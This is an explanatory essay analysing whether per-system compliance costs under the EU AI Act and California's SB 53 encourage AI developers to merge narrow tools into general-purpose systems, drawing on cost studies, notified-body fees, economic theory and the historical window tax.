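# Do per-system compliance costs push AI developers toward general-purpose models?

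## What AI rules attach to and what compliance costs

Compliance costs are the money and staff time that a firm spends to meet legal requirements. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) create these costs in different ways. Some require a developer to publish a safety plan, some require a seller to test and document each product before sale, and some require the organisation that uses a product to assess its effects on people. Besides reducing profits, these costs can influence what a firm builds, depending on whether they apply once per firm or again for each product. A cost that recurs with every product is a reason to offer fewer products.

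A software firm might sell ten narrow AI tools, each built for one task or a few related tasks. One sorts job applications, another scores exams, another rates loan applicants, and the other seven do work of similar consequence. The firm could merge all ten into one general assistant. If complying with the law costs roughly the same for every system on the market, the firm would pay that cost once instead of ten times. Whether firms really face such a saving, and whether it is large enough to change what they build, matters for safety. A common argument for narrow AI is that a tool with one job is easier to test and contain, and a safety rule that made such tools uneconomic would partly defeat its own purpose.

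A system is the product that people use, and it contains one or more models (the trained networks) plus an interface, instructions and safeguards. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains GPT models. Our imaginary firm's ten tools are ten systems, but they may already all run on one general-purpose model (a model that can perform many different tasks and go into many products). A charge per system would then push the firm to combine its products without changing the model. So a per-system cost directly encourages firms to build broad systems, but encourages them to use general-purpose models only to the extent that broad systems need them.

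Economists call a cost fixed if it stays the same however much a firm produces, and marginal if it is the extra cost of one more unit. Which label fits depends on the unit. The technical file for an exam-scoring tool is a fixed cost with respect to customers, since the thousandth school adds nothing to it, and a marginal cost with respect to systems, since an eleventh tool needs an eleventh file. For a firm that is thinking about merging, compliance costs fall into three classes:

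- A firm-level cost, F, which the firm pays once however many systems it offers.
- A per-system cost, S, which the firm pays again for each system, whatever the number of its uses.
- A per-use cost, U, which somebody pays for each purpose that a system serves.

With one use per tool, the ten tools cost F + 10S + 10U. The assistant, which serves the same ten uses, costs F + S + 10U. Merging the tools therefore saves only 9S, and it saves less if S is larger for a broad system than for a narrow one. How much merging reduces the total depends on S's share of actual compliance costs.

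### Developer, model, system, use

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies mainly to the developer. It covers firms that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, a threshold given in Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. These larger firms must publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* contrasts the act's focus on development with laws that regulate deployment, and gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. Most of the compliance cost is per firm rather than per product, because one safety framework covers all of a developer's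 products. The exception is the transparency report required for each new frontier model.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 under some political threat. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that casts doubt on whether states can enforce such laws, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *New State AI Laws are Effective on January 1, 2026* (2025). In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at model development, as reported in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Neither repealed SB 53, and in July National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) listed its duties as in effect. By October, New York and Illinois had also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the think tank AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Some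 proposals would make the developer the main unit of AI regulation everywhere.

The European Union's AI Act contains examples of the other three units. Article 53 attaches to the model. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and security duties for models that pose systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. A provider pays these costs per model, and they depend little on how many products other firms build on it.

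The Act's heaviest duties attach to individual systems, and only to high-risk ones. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose falls in a listed sensitive area or if it is part of certain regulated products. The intended purpose is the use that the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples, so at least three of our firm's ten tools would count as high-risk. How the Act classifies an assistant with no single purpose is harder to say. The duties fall mostly on the provider, which is the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name.

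Finally, a rule can attach to a use. Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers, the organisations that use a system in their work, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment describes the process in which the deployer will use the system, the people it will affect, the likely harms and the human oversight. The duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI to score credit or to price life and health cover. It does not cover a private employer that uses AI to sort CVs. The duty has not started to apply, but since 2018 the EU's data protection law has required a similar assessment for risky kinds of personal data processing. Merging systems does little to reduce these costs. A public university that scores exams with one system and screens job applicants with another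 has two uses to assess, and it would still have two if one assistant did both jobs.

Our firm buys its model from someone else, so the duties on developers and models don't apply to it, and its customers bear most of the duties on use. The firm itself pays to comply with the high-risk regime, so any incentive EU law gives it to merge its systems must come from that regime.

### The EU timetable

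No one is yet legally required to bear the costs of that regime. The AI Act became law in 2024 and set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for high-risk systems in the listed sensitive areas, with a further year for those in regulated products. The technical standards and the national authorities were both late. In July 2026 the legislature postponed the duties through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The deployers' rights assessment moves to December 2027 along with the provider duties. The main high-risk regime will no longer cover machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery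 law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

A European firm that merged its tools in 2025 or 2026 may have been anticipating the high-risk duties, but it cannot have been trying to reduce compliance costs it was already paying under them, because they had not yet taken effect.

The transitional rule also has the side effect of discouraging merging. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly. According to the regulation's preamble, further units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. If our firm has all ten tools on sale by November 2027, it can keep selling them unchanged to private customers without taking on any duties under these provisions. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. An assistant launched in 2028 would count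 as a new system and have to meet all the duties. For some years, the cheapest option for a firm with old narrow tools may therefore be to leave them alone. How long that lasts depends on how often the tools need a redesign, and AI products usually need one soon.

### Sorting the high-risk duties

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with the changes marked. The table sorts the Act's duties by what makes their cost recur, based on what each article requires. This grouping is not in the Act itself.

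| Duty | Class | What makes the cost recur |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system (Art. 17) | Firm-level | One set of procedures can cover every system |
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | Per-system | Each system needs its own file before sale |
| Logging and instructions for use (Arts 12, 13) | Per-system | Each product needs its own logs and manual |
| Conformity assessment and registration (Arts 43, 49) | Per-system | Each system goes through the check and the database |
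| Post-market monitoring plan (Art. 72) | Per-system | The plan belongs to the system's technical file |
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Mostly per-use | Risks differ with the intended purpose |
| Data governance (Art. 10) | Mostly per-use | Data must suit the people and setting concerned |
| Human oversight (Art. 14) | Mostly per-use | A recruiter and a loan officer need different controls |
| Accuracy, robustness and security (Art. 15) | Mixed | Accuracy varies by task; one security test can cover a system |
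| Rights impact assessment (Art. 27) | Per-use | Each deployer assesses its own use |

In the table, a quality management system is a firm's documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. In a conformity assessment, the provider or an outside body checks before sale that a high-risk system meets the requirements.

The "mostly per-use" rows are the ones open to dispute. Formally, nearly every provider duty is per-system, since the Act refers throughout to "the high-risk AI system". An assistant that screens applicants, scores exams and rates borrowers would need one risk management process, while three separate tools would need three. But the content of that process depends on the system's purposes. Someone still has to check whether the assistant marks down second-language writers when scoring exams and whether it penalises a postcode when rating borrowers, and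 the test data for one check are useless for the other. Merging the tools therefore saves some paperwork but leaves the assessment work for each use. If regulators will accept a thin file for a broad system, these rows belong closer to "per-system", and the push to merge would be stronger.

The Omnibus lowers costs in several of the rows. Small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked enterprises may follow a simplified version of the quality management system, which lowers F for them. The Commission must write guidelines on which parts they can simplify. Small and medium-sized firms and the next size up, "small mid-caps", may use a shorter form for technical documentation, which lowers S for them. Deployers may reuse parts of their data protection assessments in the rights assessment, which lowers U.

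### The 2021 estimates

Cost estimates for these classes come from Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone prepared for the European Commission. The estimates are forecasts, made before anyone had complied with the requirements. The team finished the study in April 2021, the month the Commission published its draft law, and based its estimates on five requirements from a 2020 policy paper.

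The team estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The setup estimate is for a firm with 100 employees, no existing system and one product to certify. Documentation and outside review for that product account for €13,000 to €37,500 of it. The remaining €180,000 to €292,550 is firm-level cost, which covers building the procedures (€80,100 to €160,100), an information security system (€30,000), training, paperwork, and outside audits of both systems. A firm that only needs to upgrade an existing quality management system would pay about €105,000 to €137,000 at the firm level. The yearly €71,400 covers one full-time employee (€62,400) and an audit (€9,000), and the team acknowledges that a firm with such a system in place would employ that person anyway.

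The evidence for these figures is thin. They come from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, about what a small medical device maker pays under the EU's medical device law. At a later workshop, six of eleven respondents judged his figures the most realistic. The figures also include outside audits, which the final Act mostly doesn't require. According to the preamble to the 2026 regulation, biometric systems are the only listed sensitive use that currently falls within the scope of outside assessment bodies, so the provider of a CV sorter or an exam scorer assesses its own compliance. Without the two audits, the firm-level figure falls to roughly €115,000 to €195,000. But the team also lowered its estimate by leaving out legal advice and the cost of delayed launches, and by pricing labour at €32 an hour, which most of the experts it consulted thought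 too low for AI staff.

The other much-quoted number is €29,277 a year. It is quoted as the cost for each system, and the study's summary does attach it to "a single AI product", but Renda and colleagues calculated it per "AI unit", which their method section defines as €170,000 worth of AI development. A system costing €340,000 therefore counts as two units, and one costing less than €170,000 counts as a fraction of a unit. They chose this measure so that the estimate would rise linearly with total AI investment.

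That choice means the figure can't show whether merging systems lowers compliance costs. Suppose our firm's ten tools cost €170,000 each to develop, and the assistant costs €1.7 million. Both options come to ten units and about €293,000 a year. If the assistant cost half as much, the estimate would also halve, but only because the firm had spent less on AI. It would be wrong to multiply €29,000 by ten tools, compare the result with €29,000 for one assistant, and conclude that merging saves 90 per cent, because the €29,000 applies to each €170,000 of development spending, not to each system.

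Of the €29,277 yearly cost, robustness and accuracy take €10,733, human oversight €7,764, documents and record-keeping €4,390, information for users €3,627 and training data €2,763. If documents and information count as per-system costs and the other three as per-use, 73 per cent of the total depends on the number of uses. Moving the €5,000 for security testing to the per-system side lowers that to 56 per cent. Both the division and the forecast are rough, but on either version more than half of the yearly cost would remain if a developer merged several systems into one. The team also expected the total to fall by about 36 per cent by 2025, to €18,629 per unit, as firms learned and as their existing practices came to cover more of the requirements.

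### The dispute over €400,000 and €31 billion

Within months, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft law, used the same study to make much larger claims. Benjamin Mueller's report for the think tank, announced in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years, with almost 20 per cent less investment in AI. He wrote that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would face up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk product, or about 40 per cent of its profits.

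CEPS, the think tank behind the original study, responded in September 2021 with *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. It mainly objected that Mueller had reached the €31 billion figure by applying the full compliance cost, about 17 per cent of development spending, to all AI investment in Europe. The duties cover only high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be 10 per cent of all AI systems and the Commission put at 5 to 15 per cent. He had also ignored what firms already do. A company that routinely tests its product for accuracy does not incur that cost because of the Act.

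Mueller's €31 billion figure comes from the study, but it assumes a law that regulates every AI system in Europe, and no such law was under consideration. The study's high-growth series for the EU adds up to €31.3 billion for 2021 to 2025 at 100 per cent coverage and with no allowance for existing practice. At 10 per cent coverage and with the allowance, the same series adds up to €2.4 billion, or about €4.4 billion with conformity assessments. It is reasonable to argue that 10 per cent is too low, but the €31 billion figure requires coverage near 100 per cent.

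CEPS's objection to the €400,000 figure was weaker. Its reply describes Mueller's number as different from the study's and suggests that he simply added €330,000 and €71,400. Perhaps he did, but the study adds the same costs, giving a total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm of 100 people to set up and maintain a quality management system and have one product examined. The mistake is to use €400,000 as a typical cost. It is the top of the range, in the first year, for the first product, at a firm that starts with no quality management system. Mueller's announcement also applied the figure to an enterprise that "deploys" a high-risk system, but the duty to have a quality management system falls on providers, so a school that buys an exam scorer does not have to set one up.

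The two sides disagreed about how much compliance would cost. Neither asked whether a firm would pay less if it sold one broad product instead of ten narrow ones, and they could not have learned this from the study because of its unit of account.

### The largest item is paid per firm

The quality management system is the largest single item in the estimates, and it is part of F, the firm-level cost. Renda and colleagues say that firms with several AI products can spread most of its cost across them, and that another product adds relatively little once the system is certified. A firm-level cost of €180,000 to €292,550 comes to about €18,000 to €29,000 per tool for a firm with ten tools, while a start-up with one tool bears the full amount.

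Compliance also costs larger firms less per employee. The team assumed that half of most set-up costs do not vary with the number of employees. On that assumption, a firm of 50 people pays €216,000 to €319,000 in its first year with one product, only about a fifth less than a firm of 100. Some of the small firms they interviewed said they might stay out of regulated uses. Others may buy from a provider that has already paid these costs, which would increase the dependence of many firms on a few developers. The simplified regime for small firms should reduce these effects, but how much depends on guidelines the Commission has yet to write.

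The cost of a quality management system doesn't favour a general model. If our firm merges its ten tools, it needs the same quality management system as before and pays the same for it. If it keeps them separate and adds an eleventh, it has already paid the largest part of the entry cost, which if anything makes another narrow tool easier to justify. This cost gives a large firm an advantage over a small one, whether the large firm sells one assistant or many specialised tools.

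## When merging tools reduces compliance cost

Since the quality management system costs our firm the same either way, its decision to merge depends on the costs that recur. Merging ten tools saves the full 9S only if the assistant costs no more to assess than its ten purposes would separately, apart from the shared paperwork. It probably costs more, because someone has to check whether the purposes interfere with one another. Let n be the number of tools, each with one purpose, and let g(n) be the extra cost of assessing a single system with n purposes. The firm's compliance costs are then:

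- for separate tools, F + n(S + U)
- for one merged system, F + S + nU + g(n)

F and nU appear in both lines and cancel out, so merging reduces compliance cost when

(n − 1)S > g(n)

The left side is the saving from preparing one technical file, one manual and one registration instead of n of each, which is zero for a firm with only one tool. The right side is the cost of examining a broader product.

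Here, S should be the cost of one more file for a firm that has already written several. If all ten tools run on the same model, much of the second file can be copied from the first and edited, and the tenth may take only an afternoon. Merging the tools then saves far less than nine times the cost of the first file.

The extra cost g(n) comes from checks that separate tools don't need. If one assistant both scores exams and sorts job applications, the assessor must check whether an applicant's details could appear in a teacher's session, whether an instruction written for one task changes the results of the other, and whether staff trained to supervise one use will start using the assistant for the other.

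### How fast the extra cost grows

If each purpose after the first adds the same amount, c, then g(n) = (n − 1)c, and merging saves money whenever S is larger than c, whatever the number of tools. In that case, a firm that saves by merging two tools saves more by merging ten, so compliance costs push it to merge all its tools into a single system.

If the assessor has to check every pair of purposes and each check takes k days, then g(n) = kn(n − 1)/2, and merging all n tools into one system saves work only while n is below 2S/k. If S is two days and k is a quarter of a day, merging ten tools into one system saves 18 days of per-system work and adds 11.25 days for checking 45 pairs, a net saving of 6.75 days. Merging them into two assistants with five purposes each saves 16 days and adds only 5, a net saving of 11. For a firm with many tools, total work is lowest at √(2S/k) purposes per system,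 which is four with these numbers.

Real purposes fall somewhere in between, since some pairs are largely unrelated. Still, if each added purpose is harder to assess than the last, a per-system cost encourages developers to build a few products that each serve several purposes, rather than one that does everything. The EU has postponed its high-risk duties, so they have not yet produced any data on this.

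### A worked example from a price list

Prices published by BSI, the UK's national standards body, give some indication of S and g(n). BSI hopes to become a notified body (an outside assessor approved by an EU country) under the AI Act. Its *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) sets a standard rate of €4,356 a day for reviewing a system's technical documentation and, potentially, its datasets and models. Each review takes at least three days, and any extra time is added in half-day steps. A review takes longer if the documents are incomplete, if BSI has to request more evidence, if the system uses several AI techniques, or if its intended purpose is complex (BSI's example is "multiple objectives").

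Ten separate tools therefore cost at least 10 × 3 × €4,356, or €130,680. The merged system's cost depends on how many days each of its nine added purposes takes. BSI gives no figure for that, so the values in the first column below are assumptions.

| Days per added purpose | Total days | Cost of merged system | Saving from merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | €32,670 | €98,010 |
| 1 | 12 | €52,272 | €78,408 |
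| 2 | 21 | €91,476 | €39,204 |
| 3 | 30 | €130,680 | €0 |
| 4 | 39 | €169,884 | −€39,204 |

Merging saves no time once each added purpose takes three days, because a separate tool also takes three days. The days in the first column include both U and a share of g(n), which the invoice would not list separately. If checking an exam scorer takes one day whether it is a separate tool or part of a merged one, then U is one day and S is two. In that case, g(10) is zero if each added purpose takes one day, and 18 days, or 9S, if each takes three.

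The three-day minimum raises S for simple products. A developer pays for three days even if an assessor could review the tool in one, while adding a simple purpose to a larger system might take only half a day of review. Under this price list, the case for merging is therefore strongest for the simplest tools. The daily rate does not affect the break-even point, because it changes the cost of separate and merged systems in the same proportion. This applies both to BSI's "dedicated" review, which costs €10,925 a day and offers more predictable scheduling, and to its discounts of 10 to 20 per cent for small and medium-sized firms.

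The application fee starts at €6,535 and rises with the number of sites a firm has, not the number of AI systems, so it belongs in F. A firm builds its quality management system once, but the audit of it costs €2,390 a day, and its length depends partly on how many AI systems the firm has and how many are high-risk. If each system after the first added half a day, auditing ten tools would cost €10,755 more than auditing one assistant, though BSI also allows extra time for a complex scope, which could narrow the difference.

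These prices show how the fees are structured, but few firms will ever pay them. BSI was not approved to do this work when it issued the list in October 2025, and in August 2026 its web page for the list, *AI Notified Body Fees for Conformity Assessment Activities*, still described it as working towards designation. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects bottlenecks as the deadlines approach.

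More importantly, the fees cover only the procedure in Annex VII of the Act, which most listed high-risk systems will not go through because their providers assess their own compliance. Biometrics is the exception, but Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues explain in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) that even there a provider may choose self-assessment if it fully applies the harmonised technical standards. AI in regulated products such as medical devices follows the procedure for that product, with parts of the Annex VII document review added.

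Our firm would therefore spend staff time on its assessments, with no three-day minimum, and could reuse text from one file to the next. Both make S probably smaller than BSI's prices suggest. Even at those prices, the €78,408 saving at one day per added purpose is less than 5 per cent of the €1.7 million cost of developing ten tools at €170,000 each. A firm might merge its tools for that saving if the decision were close, but it seems unlikely to rebuild products that sell well.

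### Redesigns and unregulated tools

So far the firm has had its products assessed once, but the Act requires a new conformity assessment whenever a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. Merging can raise the cost of these reassessments.

If the assistant needs 12 days of review and each of the ten separate tools needs three, merging saves 18 days at launch. If the firm then redesigns the exam scorer, the separate tool needs another three-day review. The assistant needs another 12 days if the assessor reviews all ten purposes again. That is nine days more than the separate tool needs, so two such redesigns eliminate the saving. If the assessor reviews only the changed purpose, which takes one day, the saving grows by two days with each redesign.

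The effect reverses when the firm replaces the model that all ten tools share. If the change counts as substantial, separate tools need 30 days of new reviews and the merged assistant needs 12. Merging therefore saves review time when products change together but adds to it when they change one at a time. AI developers replace models often, which favours merging, and a firm could also reduce the added time by submitting several smaller redesigns together.

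The comparison changes again if the law regulates only some of the tools. Suppose that three of the ten are high-risk and the other seven are unregulated tools such as spelling checkers and meeting schedulers. If the firm keeps the tools separate, the three high-risk ones need nine days of review, which costs €39,204 at BSI's rate. If merging brings all ten purposes into the assessment, the assistant needs 12 days and costs €52,272, so merging raises the firm's bill. If the assessor can ignore the seven harmless purposes, the assistant needs five days and costs €21,780. How the law treats a product with both kinds of purpose can therefore matter more than the size of S. A cautious firm could merge its regulated tools with each other and keep the others separate.

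### Fewer products, or fuller ones

Economists have three relevant ideas about costs like these, and each predicts something different.

Economies of scope, the subject of Panzar and Willig's *Economies of scope* (1981), exist when one firm can make two products more cheaply than two specialised firms could. If C(x, y) is the cost of producing amounts x and y of the two products, then C(x, y) is less than C(x, 0) + C(0, y). The usual reason is a shared input, such as a machine or a piece of knowledge that serves several product lines. A quality management system is also a shared input. In July 2026, the British body BSI announced a standard for such systems under the AI Act in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026).

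A firm can gain economies of scope by owning many products without merging them into one general-purpose product. Ten firms with one tool each pay a total of 10F + 10S + 10U. One firm with the same ten tools, kept separate, pays F + 10S + 10U, which saves 9F. Merging the tools saves a further 9S − g(10). Even at the lowest 2021 forecast for a firm with no existing quality system, about €115,000 without outside audits, 9F is more than €1 million. Compliance costs give a company a much stronger reason to own many tools than to merge them.

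A second idea, about fixed costs and variety, comes from Dixit and Stiglitz. *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (1977) models a market in which every product has a set-up cost, a, and customers value variety. Making fewer products saves set-up costs but reduces variety. New products enter until the last one only just covers its costs. If customers' total spending on these products, E, stays the same, the equilibrium number of products is E/(σa), where σ measures how readily customers substitute one product for another, so the number of products is inversely proportional to the set-up cost.

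If AI tools cost €170,000 each to develop, the model predicts that an assessment costing €13,068 would raise set-up costs by 7.7 per cent and reduce the number of tools on the market by 7.1 per cent, because some would be withdrawn or never launched. Each surviving tool would sell 7.7 per cent more at the same price. None would become broader, because products in the model cannot change what they do. The model also assumes that all products are equally popular. In a real market, the tools with the fewest customers would presumably disappear first, since they have the fewest sales over which to spread the cost.

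A tool can be worth more to its users than it costs and still not earn enough to stay on sale. Dixit and Stiglitz tested a suspicion, shared by many economists, that such markets produce too much variety. They found that when products are equally easy to substitute at every level of sales, the market offers exactly as many as a planner would choose if every firm had to break even, but fewer than a planner who could subsidise firms would choose. With other kinds of demand, the market can offer too many products or too few. The model leaves out safety benefits, so it cannot be used to judge whether a given compliance cost is worth paying.

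The third idea is that sellers can change what goes into each product, which merging requires. Yoram Barzel argued in *An Alternative Approach to the Analysis of Taxation* (1976) that a product is a bundle of characteristics and that a tax per unit leaves most of them untaxed. Sellers therefore have a reason to put more into each unit, such as better quality or a longer life. They have less reason to do so when the tax is a percentage of the price, because improvements that raise the price also raise the tax.

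The per-system cost S works like a per-unit tax, where the system is the unit and the number of purposes is an untaxed characteristic. U works like a tax on the purposes. Barzel's argument therefore predicts merging only to the extent that compliance costs are incurred per system, and g(n) weakens the prediction further.

### Evidence from the window tax

Britain taxed houses by their number of windows from 1696 to 1851, and the surviving records show how strongly people can respond to a charge per unit. *The Window Tax* (Oates and Schwab, 2015) uses local tax records from 1747 to 1757 for 496 homes, mostly in the market town of Ludlow. Occupants owed no window tax on a house with nine windows but sixpence on every window of a house with ten, so the tenth window cost them five shillings a year. The rate per window rose again at 15 and 20 windows.

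Nearly 19 per cent of the homes had exactly nine windows, while only 4 per cent had eight and the same share had ten. There were similar spikes at 14 and 19. In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a later sample of 170 houses in Wiltshire and Hampshire, 27 per cent had exactly seven windows, compared with only 3 per cent in the earlier sample. The two samples come from different parts of the country, but regional differences in taste are unlikely to have matched the change in the tax so closely.

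This supports half of Barzel's argument, because people had fewer of the taxed units. Oates and Schwab counted windows but did not measure their size, so their data cannot show whether people made the remaining windows larger. Larger windows would be the counterpart of broader AI systems.

The window tax records are better evidence about thresholds. Most of the response they show occurred where one more window raised the tax on all the others. The AI Act has no such step at the tenth system, but it has one at the edge of the high-risk category, where a provider goes from few duties to the full set. A similar response in AI would be many products just outside that category. Householders also tried to keep windows from being counted. Industrial buildings were exempt, so some people stored a few sacks of grain in a room they lived in and claimed it was exempt. Others boarded up their windows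 until the collector had gone.

The tax also caused losses that did not appear in the revenue figures. A family that bricked up its tenth window paid no window tax but lived in a darker house. In a simulation fitted to the 1747–1757 data, Oates and Schwab estimated that such losses equalled about 13 per cent of revenue overall, and 62 per cent of the tax paid by households that had settled just below a step in the tax. Surveys of compliance spending on AI miss similar losses, because a firm that drops a product to avoid an assessment reports no spending on it.

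### Four responses to a per-system cost

A firm facing a per-system cost can merge its tools in-house, buy a general product from another company, withdraw a tool, or redescribe the tool so it falls outside the rules. Only merging and buying move the firm towards general-purpose models. But all four reduce the number of regulated systems the firm offers, so a fall in that number is weak evidence that regulation favours general-purpose AI.

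Suppose that after December 2027 our firm has no exam scorer in the EU's database of high-risk systems. To find out why, an investigator would have to look at who now handles exam scoring and what tools they use.

| Response | Who scores the exams now | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Merge in-house | The same firm, with a broader system | The new system's documents list exam scoring among its purposes |
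| Buy a general product | Another company's general product | Purchase records, and a different provider named for the same task |
| Withdraw the tool | Teachers, or nobody | Schools lose the service, perhaps while the tool stays on sale outside the EU |
| Redescribe the tool | The same firm, with much the same software | The stated purpose changes but the schools' use of the tool does not |

A firm that buys its high-risk tools and stops providing any itself avoids F as well as S, along with the provider's share of U, but pays the supplier's price. A company with one tool saves nothing by merging, but buying could spare it its largest compliance cost. If compliance costs drive the decision, small firms should therefore be more likely to buy and large firms more likely to merge. Buying helps only if the supplier takes on the provider's duties. A firm that puts its own name on another company's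 high-risk product is still the provider and still pays those costs.

Redescription can also lead a firm to make a narrower product instead of merging tools. As Jacobs and colleagues explain, a system in a listed area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or prepares an assessment without materially influencing the decision. To qualify, our firm might turn its exam scorer into a narrower tool that flags inconsistent marks after a teacher has graded the papers. The Act doesn't allow this exemption for listed systems that profile people, so much CV-sorting software can't qualify.

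An investigator would need to know how schools use the product to tell whether its purpose has changed or only its marketing. If teachers still enter the tool's marks without reading the papers, only the marketing has changed.

In-house merging can also happen only on paper. The firm could put its ten existing tools behind one login, name the bundle and document it as a single system. If an assessor accepted this, the firm would save most of 9S while each tool kept running on its own narrow model. The count of systems would fall from ten to one without any move to a general-purpose model. An investigator could detect this by checking whether the firm had retired the old models or was still running them behind the shared login.

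## How the EU AI Act treats general-purpose products

Putting ten tools behind one login cuts our firm's compliance costs only if the bundle counts as one system under the law and that system is high-risk. For our firm's tools, high-risk status depends on whether the intended purpose stated by the provider is among the sensitive uses in Annex III of the AI Act. The provider classifies its own system before putting it on the market and, on a literal reading of the Act, can ignore whatever else the product can do. US medical device law relies on a similar test of intended purpose.

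This could give general products a large advantage. Suppose one company sells an exam scorer and another sells an assistant "for work and study", both built on the same model. A teacher can use either to mark essays. On a literal reading, the Act treats only the exam scorer as high-risk, because only its seller says the product is for marking exams.

If our firm could sell a general assistant without mentioning hiring, exams or credit, it would save far more than by merging its tools. Merging three high-risk tools into one high-risk assistant changes its compliance costs from F + 3S + 3U to F + S + 3U + g(3). With the general assistant, the firm would pay none of these costs, not even F and U, though its customers might have to pay U instead.

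### Selling an exam scorer as a general model

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) predicts that some firms selling AI to schools will present their products as general-purpose models, with education as one of many uses, rather than as high-risk systems. The duties on general-purpose models are lighter, even for models that pose systemic risk. These firms would therefore have fewer requirements to meet, while keeping the same access to schools and potentially the same effect on pupils.

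This is a hypothesis, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the Act is too new for there to be much evidence of such behaviour. They also base the firms' motive partly on the €400,000 figure, which is too high for a typical system. But rewriting a sales page costs almost nothing, so a much smaller saving would be enough of a motive.

The prediction is weaker in treating "model" and "system" as alternatives. Schools use products rather than bare models, and such a product is a system whatever its seller calls it. One company can owe duties on both the model and the system. Offering a general-purpose product to avoid per-system costs therefore depends on the product's stated purpose. It works only if the company can leave exam scoring out of its documents and still sell to schools that want exams scored.

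Many companies had reason to think they could pass a provider's duties to the users of a general-purpose product. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) sets out the reasoning for products such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT: the user decides what to do with them, so the user, not the developer, defines the intended purpose and may have to take on those duties.

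### Paragraph 12

The European Commission took a different view in its May 2026 *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Under paragraph 12, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable, the system's intended purpose "will be deemed to also encompass high-risk use cases" unless the provider's documents consistently limit the system's use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies in particular where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

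Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service does not keep a product out of the high-risk category if the provider's examples, advertising or product positioning promote that use. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. An assistant for schools would be high-risk if its terms forbade grading but its advertisement showed a teacher uploading a stack of exam papers.

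Under the draft, not mentioning exam scoring puts the product in the high-risk category, although the literal reading suggested that it would keep the product out. Smith (2026), in *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, noted within two days that the passage contradicted assumptions some people had made about general-purpose assistants. DLA Piper describes the passage as, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and adds that many providers already advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. In *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026), the law firm Wilson Sonsini concludes from more than 130 pages of examples that the Commission means to apply the high-risk regime broadly.

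A provider that excludes no uses could face a long assessment. Annex III lists 25 uses in eight areas, including border control and the dispatch of ambulances. Under the assumptions of the BSI example, an assistant that could plausibly serve all of them would need 27 days of review (two days of per-system work and one for each use). That would cost about €118,000 at BSI's standard rate, not including any check of how the uses interfere with one another. A large developer could easily afford the fee, but the underlying work would be much harder because it would require suitable test data for borrowers, apprentices, asylum seekers and everyone else the listed uses affect. Most providers will presumably exclude most of the uses.

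A provider that wants to exclude high-risk uses has to know which uses those are. In education, the European Commission distinguishes assessment that counts towards a grade or qualification from feedback that helps a pupil learn. A pronunciation-coaching tool is not high-risk, but a learning assistant that writes a report after each unit is high-risk if the report contains grades and the teacher uses them for the final mark. To stay out of the high-risk category, the seller of a general tutor would have to exclude such grading in its manual, advertising and technical file, and could not plausibly offer a "generate grades" button.

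### Several systems, one decision

A provider might also split a high-risk tool into parts that each look harmless, rather than merge tools. For example, one program could extract qualifications from job applications, another compare them with the vacancy, and a third rank the applicants. Paragraph 75 of the draft treats these parts as a single AI system for classification if together they materially influence a decision about an individual, so a part that would be exempt by itself loses its exemption. The rule also covers agentic systems, in which several AI components coordinate their actions, if the linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

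If our firm has four tools that all feed one hiring decision, the draft already treats them as one high-risk system. Merging them may then save little or none of the per-system cost S, because the firm may never have owed four separate technical files. But the draft covers only classification, and does not settle whether one file would be acceptable for four products with four version histories. Merging would still save S on tools that serve unrelated decisions, such as an exam scorer and a credit scorer.

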